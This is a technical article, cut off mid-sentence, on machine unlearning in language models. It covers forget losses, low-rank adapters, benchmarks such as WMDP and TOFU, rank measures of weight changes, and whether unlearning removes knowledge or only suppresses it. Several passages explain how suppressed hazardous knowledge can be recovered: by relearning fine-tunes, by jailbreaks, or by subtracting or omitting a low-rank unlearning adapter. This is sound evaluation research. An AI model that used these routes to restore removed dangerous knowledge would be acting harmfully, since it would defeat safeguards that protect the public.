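# The rank of weight changes in language model unlearning, and forgetting with low-rank adapters

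## How unlearning changes a model's weights

Unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, some of which contains unwanted material, such as a private person's details, long passages from a copyrighted novel, or facts that would help someone build a biological weapon. The cleanest remedy is to delete that text and retrain the model from scratch, but this is too expensive to repeat for every request. Most unlearning methods instead train the finished model a little further, with an objective that makes the unwanted knowledge harder to produce. This extra training changes the numbers in the model's weight matrices.

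### Weights, activations and the weight change

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token inside the network as a vector, a list of numbers called activations. In a mid-sized model, this vector often has 4,096 entries. Each layer transforms the vectors, mostly by multiplying them by weight matrices. If $x$ is the input vector and $W$ the matrix, the output vector is $h = Wx$, and each entry of $h$ is a weighted sum of all the entries of $x$. In the transformer, the standard network design for language models, every layer has several such matrices. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) count four in the attention part, which moves information between tokens, and two in the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

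Fine-tuning means continuing the training of an existing model on a smaller body of text. At each step the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from what the trainer wants. It also computes the gradient, the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the other way. In full fine-tuning every weight may change. Subtracting the original matrix $W_0$ from the unlearned matrix $W_u$ gives the weight change

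$$\Delta W = W_u - W_0,$$

one such matrix for each weight matrix in the model. Since $W_u x = W_0 x + \Delta W x$, the unlearned layer still computes everything that the original layer computed and then adds $\Delta W x$ on top. Where $\Delta W x$ is zero, the layer treats that input exactly as before. (Deeper in the network the inputs themselves have also shifted, because earlier layers have changed.)

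The entries of $\Delta W$ are usually tiny after full fine-tuning. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) reports that learning rates, which set the size of each training step, are usually between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$, and that they are kept this low to protect the rest of the model. The size of the change is separate from its directions, since doubling every entry of $\Delta W$ doubles the change without altering its directions.

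### Two sets of data and four losses

Unlearning uses two sets of text. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. In the privacy setting, the two together make up the training data. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal result as a model that behaves as if it had been trained on the retain set alone. This definition is harder to apply to dangerous knowledge, because nobody can list all the documents the model learned it from. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses biology papers and GitHub documents as a stand-in forget set, and Wikipedia text as the retain set.

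Most methods then minimize a sum of two terms, which Abitante and colleagues write as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the trainable weights, $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the data, and $\lambda$ for the coefficient of the retain term. Without the retain term, the problem has useless solutions, such as a model that answers "I don't know" to everything and so has, in a sense, forgotten the forget set. The retain loss is often the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. Another common choice is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from those of the original model.

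The simplest forget loss is gradient ascent. Write $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that the model assigns to a continuation $y$ after a prompt $x$. Ordinary training minimizes $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, and gradient ascent flips the sign:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

Gradient ascent pushes the model to make the forget set as improbable as possible. Because log-probability has no lower bound, the push continues at full strength long after the text has become improbable. The model's output then quickly degrades into gibberish on every subject, which Zhang and colleagues call "catastrophic collapse."

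Gradient difference adds the retain term that gradient ascent lacks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

This pushes the model to make the forget set improbable while keeping the retain set probable. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives gradient ascent back.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forget term itself. It comes from a family of methods that train a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and it keeps only the rejected half. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the current model assigns to a forget-set text, divided by the probability that the original model assigned to it, and let $\beta$ be a constant that the trainer picks. The loss is

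$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log(1 + \rho^{\beta})\big].$$

It pushes the model to make the forget set less probable than the original model did, and the push fades as that happens. The fading is visible in the gradient, which equals the gradient-ascent gradient for each example multiplied by

$$\frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1 + \rho^{\beta}}.$$

At the start the two models agree, so $\rho$ and the factor are both 1. If each token of a 20-token answer becomes ten times less likely, the factor drops to about 0.02 at $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Abitante and colleagues use, and the example almost stops contributing. Zhang and colleagues proved, in the simple setting of logistic regression with nearly unrelated examples, that the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion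 to its logarithm under NPO. The choice of loss therefore affects the size of the weight change, separately from its directions.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, ignores output probabilities and works on activations in the middle of the network. Let $h_t$ be the activation vector of token $t$ at a chosen layer $\ell$, $h_t^{0}$ the same vector in the original model, $u$ a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout, and $c$ a scale. Then

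$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_t - c\,u \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_t - h_t^{0} \rVert^2 .$$

RMU trains the model to map every forget-set token to the same meaningless point, while leaving the activations of retain-set tokens where they were. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) shows that the gradient on a forget-set activation is proportional to $h_t - c\,u$, so training pushes each activation straight toward the common target, $c\,u$. Li and colleagues found it enough to update layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$, so $\Delta W$ is exactly zero in every other layer of an RMU model. *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026) still lists RMU among the most widely used methods.

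### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning of a large model takes a great deal of memory, since the training program must keep running statistics for every weight it updates. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues devised for ordinary fine-tuning, avoids most of that cost. It freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x .$$

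If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns. The inner dimension $r$ is the adapter rank. $A$ maps the input vector to $r$ numbers, and $B$ maps those to a vector of length $d$. The weight change $\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ therefore spans at most $r$ independent directions, whatever the training data contain. The constant $\alpha$ scales the change but doesn't affect this limit.

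Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero and the model is initially unchanged. Gradient steps then change only $A$ and $B$.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable parameters in an adapter of rank $r$ as $r$ times the sum of the matrix's input and output dimensions. A $4096 \times 4096$ matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has $16 \times (4096 + 4096) = 131{,}072$ trainable parameters, or one for every 128 entries. Hu and colleagues adapted two matrices per layer of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at rank 4, which cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

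To unlearn with a low-rank adapter, one can minimize any of the four losses over $A$ and $B$ alone. Abitante and colleagues did this with gradient ascent and NPO, at learning rates of $10^{-4}$ and above. A low-rank change can still be large, and they wanted weight changes large enough to survive the coarse rounding that shrinks a model for cheap hardware.

After training, operators can merge the adapter into the model's weights or keep it as a small separate file that runs alongside the unchanged base model. A separate adapter is convenient because operators can attach, detach or swap it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this advantage as modularity in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*. The drawback for unlearning is that anyone who holds both files can recover the original model by leaving the adapter out.

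Merging means computing $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ once, storing the result and discarding the two thin matrices. The merged model runs as fast as the original and its file has the same form as any other model's, but its weights are still the original weights plus a low-rank term. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting $BA$ recovers $W_0$, which lets an operator switch tasks quickly. After unlearning, the same subtraction would bring the knowledge back for anyone who has the adapter or can work it out.

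### Benchmarks, and what counts as forgetting

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is one of three benchmarks that recur in the literature. It contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the pairs, try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and compare the result with a model fine-tuned without those authors.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It scores an unlearned model on six criteria, including whether the model still reproduces passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about them, and whether an outsider can tell that they were in the training data.

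The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests knowledge that a model acquired in its original training. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Good unlearning lowers accuracy on these questions towards 25%, the score expected from random guessing, while scores on general exams stay about the same.

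A low score, however, can mean either that the knowledge is gone from the weights (removal) or that it is still there but doesn't reach the output (suppression). Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make this distinction precise with an example. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the training text said so. If unlearning had removed the founding year, the final weights would not differ predictably between the two cases. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ would be zero: $I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$.

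The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a level between suppression and full removal, at which the model's internal representation of the knowledge is weaker but can still be partly recovered. It classes most gradient-based methods as suppression, the lowest level. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures more broadly that existing methods in general leave the knowledge in the hidden activations and only block it from reaching the output.

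A model's answers alone don't show whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, and took the probes' near-random accuracy as a sign that their method did more than hide the knowledge. Deeb and Roger object that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, still extract knowledge from RMU models on which probes fail, so probes can miss knowledge that remains in the weights.

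Their alternative is a relearning test. They gather facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them at random into two sets, T and V. The developer unlearns both. The tester then fine-tunes the unlearned model on T (628 facts in their experiments) and measures its accuracy on V (157 facts). Since T contains no information about V, any V answers the model recovers must have still been in its weights. The control is a model that never learned either set, and training it on T should not improve its accuracy on V. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) uses a variant in which the tester removes every mention of a chosen name from the relearning data, then checks whether the retrained model produces that name.

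Deeb and Roger divide the unlearned model's accuracy on V after this retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. A ratio near 1 means that retraining restored almost all of the lost accuracy. The ratio stays well above 0 even if retraining restores nothing, because a model that guesses still gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right. If the original model scores 60%, guessing gives a ratio of about 0.42.

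Recovering the knowledge through fine-tuning is strong evidence that it was suppressed, but a failure to recover it may only mean that the fine-tuning was too weak, or that the unlearning method made the model hard to fine-tune at all.

A weight change $\Delta W$ may remove knowledge or only suppress it, and which it does could depend on how many directions the change uses, which directions they are, or how large the change is. These properties can vary independently. For example, two changes may each use ten directions but share none, and one may be a hundred times larger than the other. How many independent directions does the weight change use after unlearning, and do measurements support the common claim that the number is effectively low? Does unlearning through a low-rank adapter remove knowledge as deeply as unlearning that updates every weight? If the change is low-rank, can someone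 find it and subtract it to restore the knowledge?

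## What it means for a weight change to have low rank

Counting the independent directions in a weight change requires taking the matrix apart. The standard tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into a sum of pieces that each handle one direction. For a change $\Delta W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns,

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{q} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad q = \min(m,n).$$

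The $v_i$ are input directions, unit vectors that are all perpendicular to one another. The $u_i$ are output directions, also perpendicular unit vectors. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$ are the strengths that link them. For an input vector $x$ this gives

$$\Delta W x = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,u_i .$$

Each piece takes the input's component along $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the output along $u_i$. The list of singular values is called the spectrum of the matrix.

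The singular values give two measures of the size of $\Delta W$. The squared Frobenius norm $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. Researchers often call it the energy, so $p_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ is the share of the energy in direction $i$. The spectral norm $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2$ is $\sigma_1$, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input.

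### Ways of counting directions

The exact rank is the number of nonzero singular values. For a low-rank adapter, it can't exceed the adapter rank. For a fully fine-tuned matrix, it is not very informative, because almost any training leaves every singular value at least slightly above zero. Altaf (2026) says in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* that real updates are full rank in the strict sense. For example, a $2 \times 2$ diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.001 has exact rank 2, though it does almost nothing along its second direction.

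Softer measures of rank are meant to leave out directions that contribute little to the weight change. The simplest is a threshold count, the number of singular values above some fraction of the largest, such as 1%.

The energy rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold a chosen share of the energy, usually 90%:

$$k_{0.9} = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i \le k} p_i \ge 0.9\Big\}.$$

It comes from statistics, where analysts use the same rule to decide how many principal components (the main directions of variation in a data set) to keep. Zoldi (1996) used such a count, with a general fraction $f$ in place of 0.9, to study chaotic physical systems. *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray data* gives 70% to 95% as the usual range for this fraction and calls choosing a level the obvious problem with the technique. For the weight changes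 of language models, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses 90%.

The stable rank divides the total energy by the energy of the strongest direction:

$$\mathrm{sr}(\Delta W) = \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

Rudelson and Vershynin (2005) introduced this ratio as the "numerical rank" in *Sampling from large matrices*. They wanted to know how small a random sample of a large matrix can be and still approximate the whole well. The answer depends on the numerical rank, which never exceeds the exact rank.

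The entropy rank is what the phrase "effective rank" originally meant. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, worked on signal-processing problems in which a computer has to search for the parameters that lower a matrix's rank. Ordinary rank jumps from one whole number to the next, which makes it useless for a gradual search, so they defined a version that varies continuously. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, $q_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, and take

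$$\mathrm{erank}(\Delta W) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big).$$

The exponent is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is zero when one share is 1 and the rest are 0, and highest when all shares are equal. With $n$ equal shares, the entropy is $\ln n$, so the entropy rank is $n$. Del Giudice (2020) explains such indices as the number of perpendicular dimensions of equal variance that would be equivalent to the actual, uneven ones. Roy and Vetterli proved that the entropy rank lies between 1 and the exact rank, and that it doesn't change when the matrix is multiplied by a constant.

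Their definition uses the singular values. Putting the energy shares $p_i$ into the same formula instead can change the result by a factor of hundreds.

### One matrix, seven answers

Suppose a $4096 \times 4096$ weight change has singular values 8, 4 and 2, and its other 4,093 singular values are all 0.05. Its exact rank is 4,096 because none of them is zero.

The total energy is $64 + 16 + 4 + 4093 \times 0.0025 \approx 94.23$. Dividing by 64 gives a stable rank of about 1.5.

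The three strong directions hold $84 / 94.23$, or 89%, of the energy, so the energy rank at a threshold of 89% is 3. Reaching 90% takes another 0.81 units of energy. Each weak direction adds only 0.0025, so this requires 324 weak directions, and the 90% energy rank is 327. The 95% energy rank is 2,212.

The singular values add up to 218.65, and the weak directions contribute 204.65 of that, or 94%, so the entropy rank is about 3,240. If the singular values are squared first, the weak directions' share falls to 11% and the same formula gives about 6.3. Counting only singular values above 1% of the largest gives 3, because the weak ones are 0.05 and the cutoff is 0.08. With a cutoff of 0.5%, the count is 4,096.

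Altaf shows how several of these measures are related. They belong to one family, the Rényi ranks

$$R_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

in which a higher order $\alpha$ gives the strongest directions more weight. Order 0 is the exact rank, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 the formula becomes the entropy rank computed from squares. Order 2 is the participation ratio, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, and the limit of infinite order is the stable rank. For the example these come to 4,096, then 6.3, 2.0 and 1.5. The value can only fall as the order rises, whatever the matrix.

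These numbers are all correct. They differ because the matrix has three strong directions and a very long, weak tail, and each measure counts a different amount of the tail. Which measure is useful depends on the purpose. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026), which trains models to be easy to compress, prefers the entropy rank because stable rank can stay near one when a single singular value dominates, even if many other directions are active. That sensitivity to the largest singular value makes stable rank more useful for measuring how strongly a change is concentrated at the top of the spectrum. A claim that a change has "low effective rank" can't be interpreted without knowing the measure and, for an energy rank, the threshold.

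### What to compare a spectrum with

A named measure still needs a yardstick. Even pure noise has uneven singular values, so by most of these measures a random matrix falls well short of full rank. For a matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers, Altaf gives the stable rank as approximately

$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2},$$

which is a quarter of full rank when the matrix is square. The other values for noise follow from the known distribution of a large random matrix's singular values.

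| Measure | Worked example | Random 4096 × 4096 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Threshold count (1% of largest) | 3 | about 4,040 |
| Entropy rank, from singular values | 3,240 | about 3,300 |
| 90% energy rank | 327 | about 2,090 |
| Entropy rank, from squares | 6.3 | about 2,480 |
| Participation ratio | 2.0 | about 2,050 |
| Stable rank | 1.5 | about 1,020 |

A weight change can look diffuse by entropy rank, as if it used most of the available directions about equally, but concentrated by stable rank. One matrix has an entropy rank of 3,240 out of 4,096, and noise scores only 2% higher, but by stable rank the matrix is about 700 times more concentrated than noise. The score for noise also depends on the shape of the matrix. In Altaf's calculations for one small model, the stable rank of noise ranges from 25% of the maximum for square matrices to 53% for the most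 elongated ones.

All of these measures ignore scale, so the random matrix's norm doesn't affect its score, but it does matter when comparing individual singular values. A random matrix with the same Frobenius norm as the example, about 9.7, would have a largest singular value of about 0.3. Noise of that size could easily produce the singular values of 0.05, but not those of 8, 4 and 2.

The original weights are a harder standard than noise, since training has already given them structure. Altaf found that in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, their stable rank averages 18% of the maximum, compared with 44% for noise. The gap can be much smaller for energy rank. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* reports that one $4096 \times 4096$ attention matrix in Llama-2-7B needs about 2,000 directions for 90% of its energy, barely fewer than noise. *Low-Rank Compression of Pretrained Models via Randomized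 Subspace Iteration* (2026) notes that such slow decay of the singular values is common in large pretrained models. A change that is more concentrated than noise may therefore be no more concentrated than the matrix it modifies.

A weight change that beats both standards is still weak evidence of what the training taught. Altaf subtracted two released checkpoints that turned out to be unrelated, with no shared starting point, and the difference still had a stable rank 4.4 times lower than that of noise. Altaf's remedy is a matched control, another fine-tune of the same model with the same settings, on data without the content under study. For unlearning, the natural control would be an equally long fine-tune on ordinary text, with nothing to forget.

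### Size, sparsity, layers and alignment

Rank is easily confused with other properties of a change, including its size. If $\Delta W$ has 0.0001 everywhere on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the change is negligible, but all 4,096 singular values equal 0.0001. Its 90% energy rank is therefore 3,687, the highest possible, and every other measure above gives 4,096. A change with one singular value of 10 and the rest zero has rank 1 by every measure, but it can stretch an input 100,000 times as much.

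That diagonal matrix is also sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. Only 4,096 of its 16.8 million entries are nonzero, so a sparse change can have full rank. A matrix with 0.001 in every entry has no zeros but has rank 1, because all its rows are identical. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports changes in real models that are sparse but have nearly full rank. The paper compares released models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards for good answers, and finds that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged. In the four models where the rank of the changes was measured, it averaged 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. Weights that differed by no more than $10^{-5}$ counted as unchanged, and some of the apparent sparsity may come from rounding in the stored files.

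Rank describes one matrix at a time, so it also doesn't show how many layers were changed. RMU changes only three layers but may use every available direction in each of them, while a rank-1 adapter on every matrix changes the whole model. Averaging the rank over all matrices would hide this difference. In the reinforcement-learning models, the sparse changes were spread over nearly all the matrices.

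The effect of a weight change depends most directly on its geometric alignment, meaning which directions it uses. Suppose two rank-1 changes both have singular value 8, so they are the same by every measure of rank or size. The first acts only on the part of the input along $v$, and the second only on the part along a perpendicular direction $w$. For an input that lies entirely along $v$, the first change adds a vector eight times as long as the input, and the second adds nothing.

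Altaf tested this on Qwen3-0.6B. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, had raised the model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 59.5% to 64.5%. Altaf took the singular values of the weight change from post-training, combined them with random directions, and added the result to the original model. Accuracy fell to 5.8%. The two changes had the same size and spectrum, so only the directions can explain the difference.

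One can also compare the directions of two weight changes without running the model, by measuring the overlap between the spaces spanned by their top 16 output directions. Identical spaces score 1, and random ones score 0.02 to 0.04 in Altaf's models. Two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same kind of data, with different random seeds, scored only 0.26 to 0.32. So two runs can have nearly the same spectrum but share only a modest part of their strongest directions.

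### The truncation test

A spectrum describes a matrix, while unlearning is about what a model does or stores. The truncation test connects the two. The tester takes the SVD of each $\Delta W$, keeps only its top $k$ directions,

$$\Delta W_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},$$

and runs the model with weights $W_0 + \Delta W_k$. If the model still fails the questions about the forget set and still does well on the retain set, those $k$ directions are enough to reproduce the forgetting. Repeating this for several values of $k$ gives the smallest number that works, which is a count of directions in terms of behaviour.

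No other matrix of rank $k$ is closer to $\Delta W$ than $\Delta W_k$. The error $\Delta W - \Delta W_k$ has Frobenius norm $\sqrt{\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2}$. In the worked example, keeping three directions leaves an error of norm 3.2 in a change of norm 9.7.

Ryu, Seo and Yoo (2023) ran such a test in *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*, with the aim of saving disk space. They fully fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-Large on eight language-understanding tasks and then truncated the weight changes. The average score was 89.4 with the complete change, 86.2 with the top 8 directions, 88.5 with 64 and 89.1 with 256. With 8 directions, sentiment classification lost less than one point, but the score for judging whether one sentence implies another fell from 90.1 to 83.7. They suspect that tasks with longer training, and hence larger changes,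 need more directions. Because the losses vary by task, a truncation result for one forget set may not carry over to another.

In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained rank-64 adapters on pairs of better and worse answers, then tested the top 16 directions of each finished change separately from the other 48. The top 16 produced the visible change in behaviour, while a model with only the other 48 stayed close to the original. When they trained again and cut the change back to its top 16 directions after every step, the model fell short of the full result, especially on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Truncating a finished change therefore shows how many directions it needs, but not whether training confined to that many directions would have found an equally good one, which is the relevant question for adapters.

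Truncation also makes the change smaller, which may have its own effects. Altaf halved the weaker directions of Qwen3-0.6B's post-training change, and accuracy in mathematics rose by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points. Shrinking all directions evenly to give the change the same overall size raised accuracy by 3.4 points. A careful truncation test should include, as a control, the whole of $\Delta W$ scaled to the same norm as $\Delta W_k$.

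The energy shares don't reliably predict the result either. The effect of a direction on the output is $\sigma_i (v_i \cdot x)$, which depends on the input as well as on the singular value. An input with a component of 1 along a direction with singular value 8 moves the layer's output by 8, while an input with a component of 200 along a direction with singular value 0.05 moves it by 10, although the second direction holds only 0.003% of the energy in the worked example. Later layers may also respond more strongly to one output direction than to another. *LoRA-XS* (2024) reports a related case, in which only part of the spectrum was kept for complete weight matrices in a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large model. Keeping the top singular values usually worked best, but for one type of feed-forward matrix, on two tasks, keeping the bottom ones worked better.

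A high energy rank also doesn't rule out that a few directions produce all of the weight change's effect on the task. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* points out that rebuilding a matrix accurately may take more directions than the task needs.

For unlearning, the tester has to decide how to measure whether forgetting survives truncation. A model with a truncated weight change might score near 25% on dangerous questions, the rate of random guessing, yet relearn the answers faster than the fully unlearned model. To check for this, the tester has to run the relearning test on the truncated model as well as the ordinary exam.

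## Why unlearning tends to change few directions

The argument for expecting a low-rank weight change starts with how gradient descent builds the change, one step at a time. The algebra is exact for a single input and approximate for training data with many inputs.

### One input gives one direction

Consider a layer that computes $h = Wx$, and let $g = \partial L/\partial h$ be the output gradient, which lists how fast the loss $L$ rises with each entry of $h$. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies $x_j$ and adds the result to $h_i$, so the loss rises with that weight at the rate $g_i x_j$. Collecting these rates in a matrix gives an outer product, a column vector times a row vector:

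$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = g\,x^{\top}.$$

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of $x^{\top}$, so its rank is one. For a batch of tokens, the gradient is the sum $\sum_n g_n x_n^{\top}$. This holds for any loss, because the loss affects only the vectors $g_n$.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, a paper on monitoring fine-tuned models through their weight changes, prove that repeating the step on one input adds no further directions. Let $v$ be the fixed input, $M_t$ the weight matrix after $t$ steps, and $f_{t+1}$ the loss at the next step as a function of the output $z_t = M_t v$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ is

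$$M_{t+1} = M_t - \eta\,\nabla f_{t+1}(z_t)\,v^{\top}.$$

Adding up $T$ steps gives

$$M_T - M_0 = -\eta\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla f_{t+1}(z_t)\Big)v^{\top}.$$

The bracket is a single column vector, so the whole change is one outer product and has rank one (or zero, if the steps cancel). This holds even if the loss differs at every step, as long as the input stays the same.

In a deep network, the input to a layer stays the same only if the weights before it do. The first layer that RMU trains meets this condition, since everything below it is frozen. In full fine-tuning the inputs drift. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It*, bound the drift for plain gradient descent. Between steps $q$ and $p$, the input to a layer moves by at most

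$$\lVert x^{p} - x^{q}\rVert \le C\,G\sum_{i=q+1}^{p}\eta_i,$$

where $G$ is an upper limit on the size of the gradient and $C$ limits how strongly the layer's input reacts to changes in the weights. It follows that each row of $\Delta W$ is close to a weighted sum of the $N$ training inputs. The error is at most a constant times $N\sum_t\sum_{i\ge t}\eta_t\eta_i$, which for a fixed learning rate comes to $N\eta^2T(T+1)/2$.

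The weight change grows roughly in proportion to $\eta T$ and the error bound in proportion to $(\eta T)^2$, so the approximation gets worse as training goes on. Cheng and colleagues also measured how much the layers' inputs drifted in an image classifier. In most layers, one minus the cosine between the old and new inputs stayed below 0.4. They call this highly consistent, although it allows an angle of up to 53 degrees. Unlearning may cause more drift, because gradient ascent has no natural stopping point and RMU is designed to move activations.

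### Many inputs

A sum of outer products has a rank no higher than the number of terms. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents each fact by a single vector at the last token of its subject, so the matrix of original outputs for $n$ facts has rank at most $n$. For a handful of facts, this is far below the thousands of dimensions in a layer.

Ordinary unlearning trains on every token, and each token contributes one outer product to a layer's weight gradient. TOFU's 10% forget set has 400 question-answer pairs, so even at eleven tokens per pair there are 4,400 outer products. At most 4,096 of them can be independent in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, so the number of tokens does not limit the rank of the gradient.

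The sum can still be concentrated in a few directions if its terms are similar. Ten thousand tokens with the same activation $x$ would give $\big(\sum_n g_n\big)x^{\top}$, which has rank one, and similar activations would give something close to it. Similar output gradients have the same effect. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the first few principal components of the feed-forward activations on a forget set hold most of the variance, followed by a long tail of small contributions. *Signal Frequency Imbalance and Ill-Conditioning* reports that gradients in the inner layers of language models cluster by meaning, which would also merge many terms into fewer.

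### The low-rank lemma

In *UNMERGE*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) derive a bound from this concentration. Their method removes knowledge by estimating which part of an earlier fine-tuning change came from the forget set and subtracting that part, but the algebra also applies to a change made by unlearning.

Stack the layer's $N$ forget-set inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, and suppose that $\Delta W = CX$ for some matrix of coefficients $C$. Every row of the change is then a weighted sum of forget inputs. Let $\nu_1 \ge \nu_2 \ge \dots$ be the eigenvalues of $\frac{1}{N}X^{\top}X$, which measure the average energy of the inputs along each of their main directions, and let the columns of $Q$ be the top $k$ of those directions. Then

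$$\Delta W = BQ^{\top} + E, \qquad B = \Delta W\,Q, \qquad \lVert E\rVert_F^2 \le \lVert C\rVert_2^2\; N\sum_{i>k}\nu_i .$$

The proof splits each input into a part inside the span of $Q$ and a remainder. The first parts give $BQ^{\top}$, which has rank at most $k$. The remainders have a total squared length of $N\sum_{i>k}\nu_i$, and multiplying by $C$ can stretch them by at most a factor of $\lVert C\rVert_2$. If $\nu_i$ falls quickly as $i$ grows, a small $k$ leaves a small error.

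The lemma assumes plain gradient steps and covers only changes whose rows lie in the span of the forget inputs. It also leaves out the error from drifting inputs, which Tang and colleagues take to be of order $\eta^2$. They call that rate an idealization for small learning rates.

Even under these assumptions, the error can be as large as the change. For example, two tokens with inputs $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have 99% of their energy along the first axis. If both have the output gradient $g$, the sum is $g\,(20, 0)$, which lies entirely along that dominant axis. But if their output gradients are $g$ and $-g$, the sum is $g\,(0, 2)$, entirely along the minor axis, and with $k = 1$ the lemma's bound equals the energy of the whole change. So concentrated activations produce a change along the dominant directions only if the output gradients don't cancel there. With thousands of tokens, cancellation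 would leave the change in the long tail, where no small set of directions stands out.

Cancellation is plausible in language models because forget and retain text share so much. Tang and colleagues built a forget basis and a retain basis for Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU and found an average overlap of 0.87 to 0.91 per direction, where 1 means a forget direction lies entirely in the retain space. Editing along the plain forget basis made forget and retain answers less probable together. The edit became selective only after they removed the 1,024 strongest retain directions from the forget basis.

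A rank-64 edit to the feed-forward matrices of the last 16 layers passed TOFU's statistical comparison with a retrained model ($p = 0.13$). The edit came from a formula rather than gradient training, and the result covers only one model, one data split and one random seed. It suggests that 64 directions per matrix can be enough to pass the benchmark, although these were not the dominant directions of the forget activations.

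### Adam

Plain gradient descent multiplies the whole gradient by one number, which leaves its rank unchanged. Most trainers use Adam, an optimizer that gives each weight its own scale. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m_{ij}$ of the gradient and a running average $v_{ij}$ of its square, and moves the weight by

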